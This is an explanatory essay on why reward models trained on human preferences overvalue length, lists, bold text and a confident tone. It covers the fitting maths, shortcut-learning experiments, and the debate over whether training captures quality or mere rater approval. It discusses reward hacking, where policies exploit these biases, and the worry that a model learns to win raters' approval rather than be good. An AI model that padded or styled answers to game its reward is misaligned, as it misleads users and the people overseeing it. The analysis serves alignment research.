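# Response length, formatting and tone as competitors to quality in reward models trained on human preferences

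## How a reward model is fitted to human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and ask human raters which answer in each pair is better. They fit a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters chose. Then they train the chatbot, or policy, to write answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one stage of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and as the stage that mostly shapes style. Labs now also train models on mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer and set the reward. Most open-ended questions can't be checked this way,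 so the reward usually comes from a learned score.

Policies trained with reward models tend to write long answers with bulleted lists, bold text and a confident tone. Reward models often score such answers above plainer ones that are just as good or better. This is odd because developers asked the raters about quality. The proposed explanations all depend on how the reward model derives scores from raters' choices.

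### One pair, one score

Suppose a user asks what regular exercise is good for. One answer states in 23 words that regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease and type 2 diabetes, improves sleep and mood, and helps keep muscles and bones strong. The other has 183 words. It praises the question, lists the same benefits as bullets with bold headings, restates each in a second sentence, adds one new benefit (lower blood pressure), and ends by promising that the reader will feel transformed. A rater compares the two and picks the long one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one preference pair.

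A preference dataset holds thousands of comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Two raters given the same pair agreed 72% of the time, so a single label is noisy. In some datasets, a carefully prompted language model makes the choices instead of people.

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The network processes text in word-sized pieces called tokens, and at each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that represents the text so far. Developers add a reward head, typically a single linear layer, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into one score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which keeps only the output at the last token, when the network has processed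 the whole answer.

Reward models differ in how much of the network is then trained. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model with a linear head on the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. Its developers trained it on their human preference data for only one pass, because longer training gave worse results. *OR Else* (2026) uses a much smaller set-up, which keeps the language model frozen and trains only a head of about a million parameters on 8,000 pairs. A head on a frozen network can score answers only by recombining features the network already has. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, but training still starts from those existing features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model may inherit and amplify signals in them that are unrelated to why people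 preferred an answer.

The rule for fitting the scores comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs:

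loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If both exercise answers have the same score, the model gives the rater's choice, the long answer, a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the long answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.127, whereas a 2-point lead for the short answer gives a loss of 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly changes the network far more than a pair it already ranks well.

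The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 points to every score would not change the predictions, so a score means little by itself. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

### From scores to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one update can move the policy, and it compares each score with a second network's estimate of the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that estimate with an average, sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's score with the group's mean.

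Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model the policy started as. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy maximises

r(answer) − β · log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)],

where π is the policy's probability of writing the answer, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the price. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, π₀(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Small gaps in score can therefore matter a good deal. With β at 0.05, the value behind their final policies, a lead of 0.1 points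 for the long exercise answer multiplies its odds against the short one by e², or about seven.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that β · log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss. For the exercise pair, the loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the long answer, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of the short one. The policy does not need to generate answers during training.

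Best-of-N needs no further training. The starting model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested this with N at 4, 16 and 64 on an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. Raters preferred the largest model's best of 64 to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, but preferred its answers after reinforcement learning against a reward model to the ordinary ones only 58% of the time. The best of 64 is also closer to the starting model, at about 3.2 units of KL divergence, than the final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues, which were 14 and 18 units from theirs.

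### What the label leaves out

The label on the exercise pair records only that the long answer won. The rater may have valued the extra fact about blood pressure, found bullets easier to skim, taken 183 words as a sign of effort, or been swayed by the confident ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

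Developers can ask raters for the reasons behind a choice, as WebGPT's developers did. Their raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could mark how well the references supported each claim, how relevant the claim was, and which answer was more coherent. The reward model was trained only on the final verdict of better, worse or equal, with "much better" merged into "better". Nakano and colleagues also tried training it to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons.

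Because the training data records only which answer the rater chose, very different scoring rules can fit that choice equally well. One rule might give 2 points for each distinct benefit the answer names, another might give a point for every 80 words, and a third might give 2 points to any answer with bullets. Each puts the long exercise answer exactly 2 points ahead, so each has a loss of 0.127 on this pair, and further training on it would not separate them. Separating them requires pairs in which the features favor different answers, such as a concise answer that names more benefits and a padded one that names fewer. A large dataset contains many such pairs. With enough of them, and if every feature were equally easy for the network to use, the fit should settle on roughly the weights that raters apply. But real datasets are limited, and some features are easier to use than others.

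*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) represents each comparison as a row in a table, with +1 under the chosen answer, −1 under the rejected one and 0 under every other possible answer to any prompt. The table has thousands of rows but vastly more columns, so many changes to the scores leave the loss unchanged. The paper's smallest example has three answers. Suppose one rater prefers a long answer about exercise, another prefers a short one, and nobody sees the third, a four-page essay in bold. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probability, whether it splits all the probability between them or puts nearly all of it on the essay.

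In a real network, architecture and pretraining tie the score of one answer to the scores of similar answers. Many scoring functions fit the preference data equally well, and these ties determine which one training reaches. The debate about length and formatting is therefore largely about how architecture and pretraining affect what the network learns from the data.

### Predictive features and cheap ones

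A surface feature is a property of an answer that one can identify without judging the content, such as length, lists, bold text, or hedging phrases like "it may be that". The quality concept is the network's internal representation of how good an answer is by the criteria in the raters' instructions. Whether a pretrained network has a clean representation of quality is an empirical question.

Predictivity is how often a feature alone predicts which answer raters chose. If the longer answer won 60 of 100 pairs, length has a predictivity of 60%. This is also the accuracy of the length heuristic, which always picks the longer answer. Predictivity is a property of the dataset, and for length, a word counter is enough to compute it.

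A feature's extractability is how easily training can read it out of the representations the network already has. The term comes from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) measures it by description length. Suppose half of 1,000 answers have bullets, and you want to tell someone which ones. Sending the list directly takes 1,000 bits. If the receiver already has the network's hidden states for every answer, you can instead send a probe, a simple classifier that reads the feature from those states, plus corrections for its mistakes. If a probe becomes accurate after a few examples, the message is short and the feature is highly extractable.

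This definition doesn't imply that surface features are always easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues suggest that if a network can extract who did what to whom in a sentence as easily as it can detect particular words, it may need little or no explicit evidence to rely on the deeper feature. The same could be true of quality in a reward model.

### The disagreement over length and style

In early work, Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. They treated length as a confounder and estimated the result at equal length, using a regression on raters' choices with the ratio of lengths as an input. This lowered their best policy's win rate over the human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. They also found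 that the reward model itself was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges (a table in their appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%).

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) count the summarisation work and WebGPT among several projects that noticed longer outputs and largely dismissed them as an artifact of PPO. This is slightly unfair to the summarisation team, who measured the effect and corrected for it, though they still presented it as a complication in their findings about quality. When Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to WebGPT's comparisons and ran PPO against it, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They grant that optimising for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative.

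There are four views on how length, lists, bold text and a confident tone compete with the quality that raters were asked to judge. The extractability view is that pretraining leaves surface features easier to extract than quality, and training relies on whichever features are easiest to extract. The quality-concept view is that the pretrained network already represents quality well, and preference training mostly connects the score to that representation. The rater-preference view is that people do choose longer and more structured answers, and the reward model has correctly learned this preference. The amplification view is that the reward model favours surface features only slightly, but training a policy against it makes this bias large.

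More than one of these explanations can be true. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models earn high scores without doing what developers wanted, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) blame both the compression of many human values into one number, which favours easily learned signs such as an authoritative tone, and the search pressure that then exploits those signs. The explanations still make different predictions about a new exercise pair in which the long answer adds only padding. If the reward model relies on easily learned features, it should pick the padded answer more often than raters do. If it has learned the raters' taste, it should pick that answer as often as they do. If its score rests on the quality concept, the short answer should usually win. On the amplification view, the reward model may look almost harmless on this pair, and the problem appears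 only in what the policy later writes.

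## The view that training takes up whichever feature is easiest to extract

Each step of gradient descent makes a small change that lowers the loss as fast as possible from the network's current state. Suppose the hidden states of a pretrained network encode length strongly and quality weakly. Raising the scores of long answers may then lower the loss faster than raising the scores of good ones, even if raters chose the better answer far more often than the longer one. On the extractability view, this is how reward models come to favour length, lists and bold text, and the training data need to favour these features only slightly. The best evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers controlled how predictive and how extractable each feature was, but it is hard to infer from them what happens in reward models.

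### Length against quality in a two-feature model

In a hypothetical set of preference pairs, the answers differ only in length and quality. The chosen answer is the longer one in 55.7% of pairs and the better one in 75%, and whether the longer answer wins is independent of whether the better one does. The figure for length is realistic, since *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that Singhal and colleagues counted 56–63% across open preference datasets. The figure for quality is invented.

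In a simplified example, a linear reward head receives two numbers for each pair of answers, one for length and one for quality. Each is the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers along that feature. The length number is +4 if the chosen answer is longer and −4 if it is shorter. The quality number is +1 if the chosen answer is better and −1 if it is worse. The magnitude, 4 for length and 1 for quality, is the feature's amplitude, which stands in for extractability here. The head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the score gap between the answers. Both weights start at zero.

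At that point the model gives every choice a probability of one half, so a gradient step of size η moves each weight by η/2 times the average value of its number. The average for length is 4 × (0.557 − 0.443) = 0.456, which gives a weight of 0.228η. The head multiplies this weight by the amplitude when it scores a pair, so being longer now adds 4 × 0.228η, or 0.91η points. The average for quality is 0.5, and being better adds 0.25η points. In general, the first step gives a feature with amplitude a and predictivity p an effective weight of ½a²(2p − 1)η. Because amplitude is squared, a less predictive feature can get more weight if its amplitude is large enough. With equal amplitudes, quality's effective weight would have been more than four times that of length, and length overtakes quality only once its amplitude passes about 2.1. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*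 (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for DPO with a linear score, where the first step is proportional to half the average feature difference.

If training runs until the loss stops falling, a feature's amplitude no longer affects its influence on the reward. The best effective weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0.23 for length and 1.10 for quality. The head reaches these values by putting a small weight on length, which has a large amplitude, and a large weight on quality, which has a small one.

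| Stage of training | Points for being longer | Points for being better | Answer favoured when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small step of size η | 0.91η | 0.25η | The longer one |
| Step sizes add up to about 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Neither |
| Full convergence | 0.23 | 1.10 | The better one |
| Full convergence with a strong penalty on weights | 0.15 | 0.11 | The longer one |

The second row marks the point where the weight on quality catches up with the weight on length. By then, length has nearly reached its final weight, and quality has reached a fifth of its own. If a developer stops training before this point, the model scores the longer answer higher whenever length and quality conflict.

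The last row adds weight decay, a common penalty equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, with λ set at 2. Length needs only a quarter of the weight that quality needs for the same effect on the score, so limiting how far the weights can move reduces quality's effect more than length's. More data would not help, because the figures in that row already assume unlimited data. Other ways of keeping the network near its starting point, such as a low learning rate or the single pass over the data that Nemotron-Cascade's developers chose, should push in the same direction.

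The example also shows how limited the effect is. The model never gives length more than the 0.23 points that raters' choices justify, and its error is leaving out quality. Before the crossover it picks the rater's choice 55.7% of the time when 75% was achievable, and developers would notice a reward model that poor. If longer answers also tend to be better, however, the model credits length for part of the effect of quality, and corrects this only as its weight on quality grows. If training stops partway, the model can do reasonably well on ordinary pairs and still overvalue padding.

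### When more training does not help

In the two-feature model, the better predictor always ends up with more influence after enough training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested whether this holds for networks with hidden layers. They generated examples from two classes. Each example had two hidden numbers that tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the "core" number matched the class 90% of the time. The sign of the "shortcut" number matched less often, or equally often in some runs, but always more than half the time.

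They then used amplification and nesting to control how easy each number was to recover, a property they call availability, which corresponds to extractability here. Amplification multiplies a number by a constant before mixing it into a 100-dimensional input. It can represent a feature with a wide range or one that appears in many places at once. Nesting passes the number through layers of a random network, which a classifier must in effect undo. Length looks like an amplified feature, since every extra token adds to it. Quality looks nested, because judging the exercise answers requires working out what each one claims and whether it is true.

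Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They used both to classify a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two numbers, and measured how closely the decisions followed the shortcut rather than the core. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

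When both numbers were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network leaned towards the amplified one. With enough amplification, it leaned towards the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive, and one plotted network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as amplified as the core, deeper networks had a larger bias on identical data. Networks with the usual nonlinear units were more biased than networks of the same shape with linear units, which stayed close to the optimal classifier. Networks also relied too much on whichever number was less deeply nested.

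Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplitude and average. The average here is the feature's typical value in its own class, measured in standard deviations. Equally predictive features have equal averages, so the network is always more sensitive to the amplified one. In the exercise above, length has an average of 0.14 and quality 0.67, which gives products of 0.57 and 0.67. The network is therefore slightly more sensitive to quality, and length would need an amplitude of about 4.7 to overtake it. A more available feature can thus outweigh a more predictive one, but the amplitude it needs rises quickly as its accuracy approaches chance.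 The proof assumes tightly clustered data, and the difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

Photographs gave similar results. In one dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As Hermann and colleagues made the background more predictive, networks became much worse at classifying birds on mismatched backgrounds, a far larger decline than the optimal classifier's.

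### Fast features and lasting ones

One explanation for these results uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that the network learns independently and at different speeds. In the simplest setting, a very wide network trained with squared error, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time. Patterns with larger eigenvalues are therefore easier for the network to learn.

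Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work out which patterns a network learns fastest when most of the training data share a shortcut. They train a linear network on data modeled as a few large clusters of points where the shortcut is present and some small ones where it fails. The patterns that belong to the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues. For example, if four clusters lie at right angles to each other and at unit distance from the origin, two with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, all with a variance of 0.1, the formula gives eigenvalues of 0.55 for the large clusters and 0.15 for the small ones. The network therefore learns the majority pattern almost four times as fast.

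Lim and colleagues calculated that the weights after convergence are 0.82 for each large cluster and 0.33 for each small one, so longer training would not close the gap. The gap comes from the spread of points within clusters. If the variance falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the weights become 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance in the data hardly matters. The researchers also tried penalising large outputs, but found that the majority pattern can still dominate the decision.

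This seems to contradict the finding that linear networks are nearly free of bias because the two papers measure bias differently. Hermann and colleagues subtract whatever reliance is optimal for the training data, while Lim and colleagues show that the optimal linear function for unbalanced data itself relies on the majority pattern. A developer who wants the reward model to judge quality has reason to care about both the optimal reliance and any excess. The 2026 analysis also distinguishes a cluster's distance from the origin from how common it is in the data. Moving a cluster further from the origin, which is close to amplifying a feature, speeds up learning but lowers the final weight, much as amplitude had no effect at convergence in the two-feature model. Making a cluster more common increases both the learning speed and the final weight.

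Lim and colleagues extend the account to a pretrained image network and find that the labels it drifts towards match the kernel's fast patterns better than the true labels do. But they chose those labels using the network's own predictions, which weakens the support. A bigger problem for applying the result to reward models is that the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in most of their image datasets, while length agrees with raters only about 60% of the time.

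### Measuring extractability in bits

In these experiments the researchers set availability by hand. For features that a language model learned in pretraining, they would have to measure it, and a probe's accuracy is a poor measure. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and got 93.7% accuracy. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. It scored 96.3%, because a large probe can memorise which word has which tag.

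Description length separates the two tasks. In the version that most later work uses, the sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data uncompressed. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right label. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process, roughly doubling the data each time. A feature that a probe learns from a few examples takes few bits after the first blocks. The true parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags 302. Description length therefore reflects how much data training needs to find a feature, which is the property that matters for the extractability view.

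Lovering and colleagues used this measure to predict which features a language model relies on after fine-tuning. Each of their tasks has a target feature, which determines the label perfectly, and a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. They divide the description length of the spurious feature by that of the target. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract, and a ratio near 0 means the target is much harder to extract. The training data contain a controlled share of counterexamples, in which the spurious feature appears without the target. A model that relies on the spurious feature gets exactly these examples wrong.

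The first experiment trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, in which the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to spot, the network needed counterexamples in only 0.1% of its training data to learn the right rule. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to spot (a ratio of 0.001), the network kept making mistakes even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

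In the main experiment, they fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, on 20 datasets of 2,000 examples built from templates. In some datasets the spurious feature was sentence length, and grammatical sentences were usually longer. For each dataset they found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed for nearly perfect performance. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature to extract, models often learned the right rule with no counterexamples.

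Two of the results matter for reward models. First, T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models. Lovering and colleagues suspect that this is because they attached a linear classification head to a model that had previously only produced text, which is the same change developers make when they turn a language model into a reward model. Second, BERT and T5 learned the target almost perfectly on every dataset when it was the only feature available, so a network that fails to use a feature may still have it. Lovering and colleagues do not claim to have shown that extractability causes models to rely on a feature, and they suggest testing this by changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning.

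### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

Cruz and colleagues moved the set-up from classification to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews, with a separate sentiment model supplying the reward. Positive continuations earned a high reward when the prompt had the target feature, and negative continuations did when it was absent. Every training prompt with the target feature also had a spurious feature, but some prompts had only the spurious feature.

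Three of their tasks had targets that were harder to extract than the spurious feature, and the counter-evidence that the policy needed rose with the difficulty:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative description length | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" in place of "movie" | An opening "A" | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 1% |
| A rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 5% |
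| An even number of spaces in the opening tokens | An opening dash | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 50% |

In the remaining tasks, the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, and the policy earned a high reward on the counterexamples regardless of their share of the training data.

The overall trend fits this view, but the individual steps are less reliable. The measured ratios for the first two tasks overlap, so the jump from 1% to 5% may have little to do with extractability. The 50% figure is also doubtful, because at that share the policy's reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text every time, which would earn a high reward on the counterexamples even if it never counted spaces. The task may have been too hard for the model. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the policy failed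 on prompts with neither feature.

The experiment also differs from RLHF because the competing features are in the prompt, and the policy has to learn which one determines the kind of text to write. In RLHF, length and formatting are properties of the answer. The sentiment model was also fixed from the start, so it could not learn a shortcut. The result therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning shares the bias found in ordinary fine-tuning, but the experiment does not test whether a reward model acquires that bias from preference pairs.

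### Do the toy results carry over to reward models?

A reward model can still favor easily extracted features even though its final layer is linear and Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased. That layer is linear only in the hidden states, which a deeply nonlinear pretrained network computes. Hermann and colleagues tested this kind of setup by freezing a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large set of photographs, and training only a linear layer on top of it to classify the birds. The result still depended on how easy the background was to pick up, although they report that pretraining helped. A linear head removes the bias that comes from training hidden layers but keeps any differences in amplitude left by pretraining.

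Most developers train the whole network. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found across 14 language tasks that fine-tuning often follows the kernel description when the task is posed as filling in a missing word. Under that description, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so the two-feature example applies with little change. The result may not hold for a reward model, which outputs a score from a new head rather than filling in a word.

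A second, more serious objection is that preference datasets already contain many counterexamples to the length shortcut. In both Lovering's and Cruz's experiments, the share of counterexamples is also the share of the training data that the spurious feature gets wrong. If raters pick the longer answer 56–63% of the time, length is wrong on 37–44% of pairs. That is close to the highest share either team tested, and far above the 5% that was enough for a moderately difficult target. Extractability can explain the length bias only if at least one other thing is also true. Quality could be much harder to extract than length, perhaps close to the difficulty of the space-counting task. Training could stop too early, as in the two-feature model. Or the counterexamples could be less informative than in the toy tasks, where the target is always right and each counterexample clearly contradicts the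 shortcut. Preference labels are noisy, so when a short answer wins, the model can treat the result as noise with little increase in its loss.

The third possibility seems to me the most plausible, but it weakens the toy results as evidence, because none of them used noisy labels with a target that is only somewhat predictive.

 Hermann and colleagues come closest, with a core feature that matched the class 90% of the time.

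Moya and colleagues study the preference setting directly, with a linear score and DPO. They show that a surface feature generally keeps some weight even at the optimum, either because it differs on average between chosen and rejected answers or because it is correlated with quality. In the two-feature model, this weight is the 0.23 points that length keeps at full convergence. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove it. The weight counts as an error only under their stated assumption that raters' preferences would not change if the surface feature alone did. If raters do like longer answers, the 0.23 accurately reflects their preferences.

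Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a full-sized reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model, and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and richer styles. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. The model had learned a good deal about correctness, but style could still outweigh it. They then retrained it on the same pairs with different weights, chosen by estimating how each pair affected the benchmark results. Accuracy rose to 56.6% when the incorrect answer had the richer style, fell to 73.6% when the correct answer did, and hardly changed, at 69.1%, when the styles matched. The new weights made the model rely less on style but did not improve its ability to judge correctness. This fits the finding that the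 balance of evidence in the data controls how much a model relies on a feature that is easy to extract. It does not show that style was easy to extract, because style also predicted the raters' choices in the training data.

### Predictions

If extractability explains the bias, a reward model should favour the longer answer more often than the raters whose choices trained it, even before anyone trains a policy on it. This excess should be largest in models trained briefly or under a strong penalty. Checkpoints saved during training should show that the model relies on length first and that its reliance on quality catches up later. If a model overvalues length throughout training, however long it runs, explaining the bias would require the nonlinear effects that Hermann and colleagues found, or a different account.

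On this view, lists and bold text should behave like length. A few pairs that favour them should be enough to teach the preference, and undoing it should take many more pairs in which raters choose a plain answer because it is better. Hedging phrases are also easy to detect, so a slight dislike of them among raters should become a clear penalty in the reward model. If developers remove length from the reward, training should shift some weight to the next easiest feature to extract that predicts raters' choices, and the model's concept of quality should gain less weight than they hope.

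The most direct test is to measure the description lengths of response length and response quality in the same pretrained network. If the view is right, length must have a much shorter description length than quality, and reliance on length should be weaker in language models of any size where that gap is narrower. If quality is about as easy to extract as length, the toy experiments imply that a reward model will rely on quality even with little or no counter-evidence, so the length bias must come from somewhere else.

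## The view that training reuses the network's existing concept of quality

A language model learns to predict reviews, corrections, arguments and marked essays in which people say what is good and why. On the quality-concept view, this gives the network a usable representation of what makes an answer good before preference training begins. Preference training then only has to connect the score to that representation, which may take a small change to the weights. If so, quality is about as easy to extract as length, and a modest number of preference pairs should be enough for the reward model to rely on it. People first made this argument about whether advanced AI would share human values, but the reasoning applies to any score that developers fit on top of a pretrained network.

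### Why pretraining might supply the concept

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from a thought experiment. A simulation of every molecule in a person would predict whatever that person does, so in a sense it contains the person's values. But nobody could pick out those values, because they are spread across trillions of particles. For the values to be identifiable, a model therefore needs both predictive power and what Wentworth calls a simple embedding, a small part of the model that corresponds to the values, such as one neuron or one direction in the activations.

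Trained networks have simple embeddings of many complicated things. In some image networks, a single neuron or direction responds to trees, although a tree is made of many different cells and molecules. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest. The position of each molecule, for example, makes no difference to an observer across a field. A network with limited capacity can't represent all that detail, so it learns the summary. Wentworth thinks human values are part of the summary of "human", much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of "tree", and gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of those values.

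The argument also relies on ratings, like any data on what people want, being only a proxy for it. Suppose the data are so noisy that they fit people's real values about as well as they fit the process that produced the ratings. A pretrained network can then score well from the start by using the model of values it already has, and training may never find anything better. Wentworth describes this as the system using real values as "a proxy for our proxy".

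Wentworth doubts that this will work. The data must be good enough to favour human values, yet bad enough that the network doesn't learn how the ratings were produced, and Wentworth writes that "this window may not even exist". Wentworth puts the chance of success at about 10% overall, and at only 10–20% even if the network contains a simple embedding of human values.

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, defended a related claim against an analogy with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to leave descendants, but people came to want sex itself and used contraception once it was available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, expects AI training to go wrong in the same way. Pope replies that ancestral humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so selection could not reward them for pursuing it, whereas a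 language model's training data directly includes expressions of human values.

Pope and Nora Belrose then wrote the essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1%, according to Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In a reply to Byrnes, Belrose argues that AI is easy to control because gradient descent adjusts a network's internal circuitry directly, whereas a parent or employer can only offer incentives. If that is right, preference training can strengthen the link between an existing concept and the score.

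Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that a system may easily predict what people want and still care about something else. Similarly, a reward model's hidden states may encode quality well while the reward head computes its score from another feature. Lovering and colleagues found this happening in the small models BERT and T5.

### Random mistakes and regular ones

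In the two-feature model, the better answer won 75% of pairs and the longer one 55.7%. If a software fault flips a fifth of the labels at random, these figures fall to 65% and 53.4%, and quality is still much the stronger predictor. A reward model fitted to these labels would give less confident predictions but would still rank good answers above bad ones, so in this sense training need not copy the noise.

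Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best predictor of their ratings must also predict these errors, and "what raters will approve" fits the data better than "what is good". Yudkowsky also doubts that a network's concepts resemble human ones. If they don't, the network has no human-like concept of quality for training to reuse.

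If raters choose longer answers out of habit, the habit is a regular error of this kind, and the two-feature model shows how little data is needed to detect it. A model that uses only quality has an average loss of 0.562 per pair, and one that also uses length has 0.557. The gain is less than 1%, but it passes the usual statistical test after about 400 pairs, and preference datasets often hold tens of thousands. Wentworth's window therefore closes early for a habit this common. Rarer errors take longer to detect. If a confident false claim wins over raters in one pair in a thousand, a few thousand pairs will contain almost no evidence of it. The calculation assumes that the model can measure both features perfectly, so what training finds may differ from what the data support.

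Wentworth later took a position close to Yudkowsky's on this point. In Tyre and Wentworth (2023), *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, Wentworth expects a system trained hard on ratings to end up pursuing its own concept of the rating process, because following the ratings gets more reward whenever they differ in training from what they were meant to measure. Eli Tyre suggests that a network won't have a detailed picture of the rating process early in training, and that it may already have adopted simpler ideas about what is good by the time it develops one. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks answers this sort of optimism by noting that favourable starting points can't help if training consistently rewards looking good over being good, unless developers stop early.

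*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same worry under the name "human simulator", a term from the 2022 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. That report describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault, with an added component that answers questions about what the AI has detected. Its designers can label only the cases they understand. The component would match all of those labels if it answered according to whether the diamond is there, but also if it answered according to whether a person watching the cameras would think it is. The two rules give different answers only when the camera footage is misleading, and then nobody can supply the right label.

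### Quality, approval and length as targets

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree with the optimists about whether training finds a concept of what is good or of what raters approve of. Length is a third, cruder possibility. The table shows which answer each of the three would favour in four versions of the exercise question.

| Pair of answers | Quality | Rater approval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer against a longer one that adds a true benefit | Longer | Longer | Longer |
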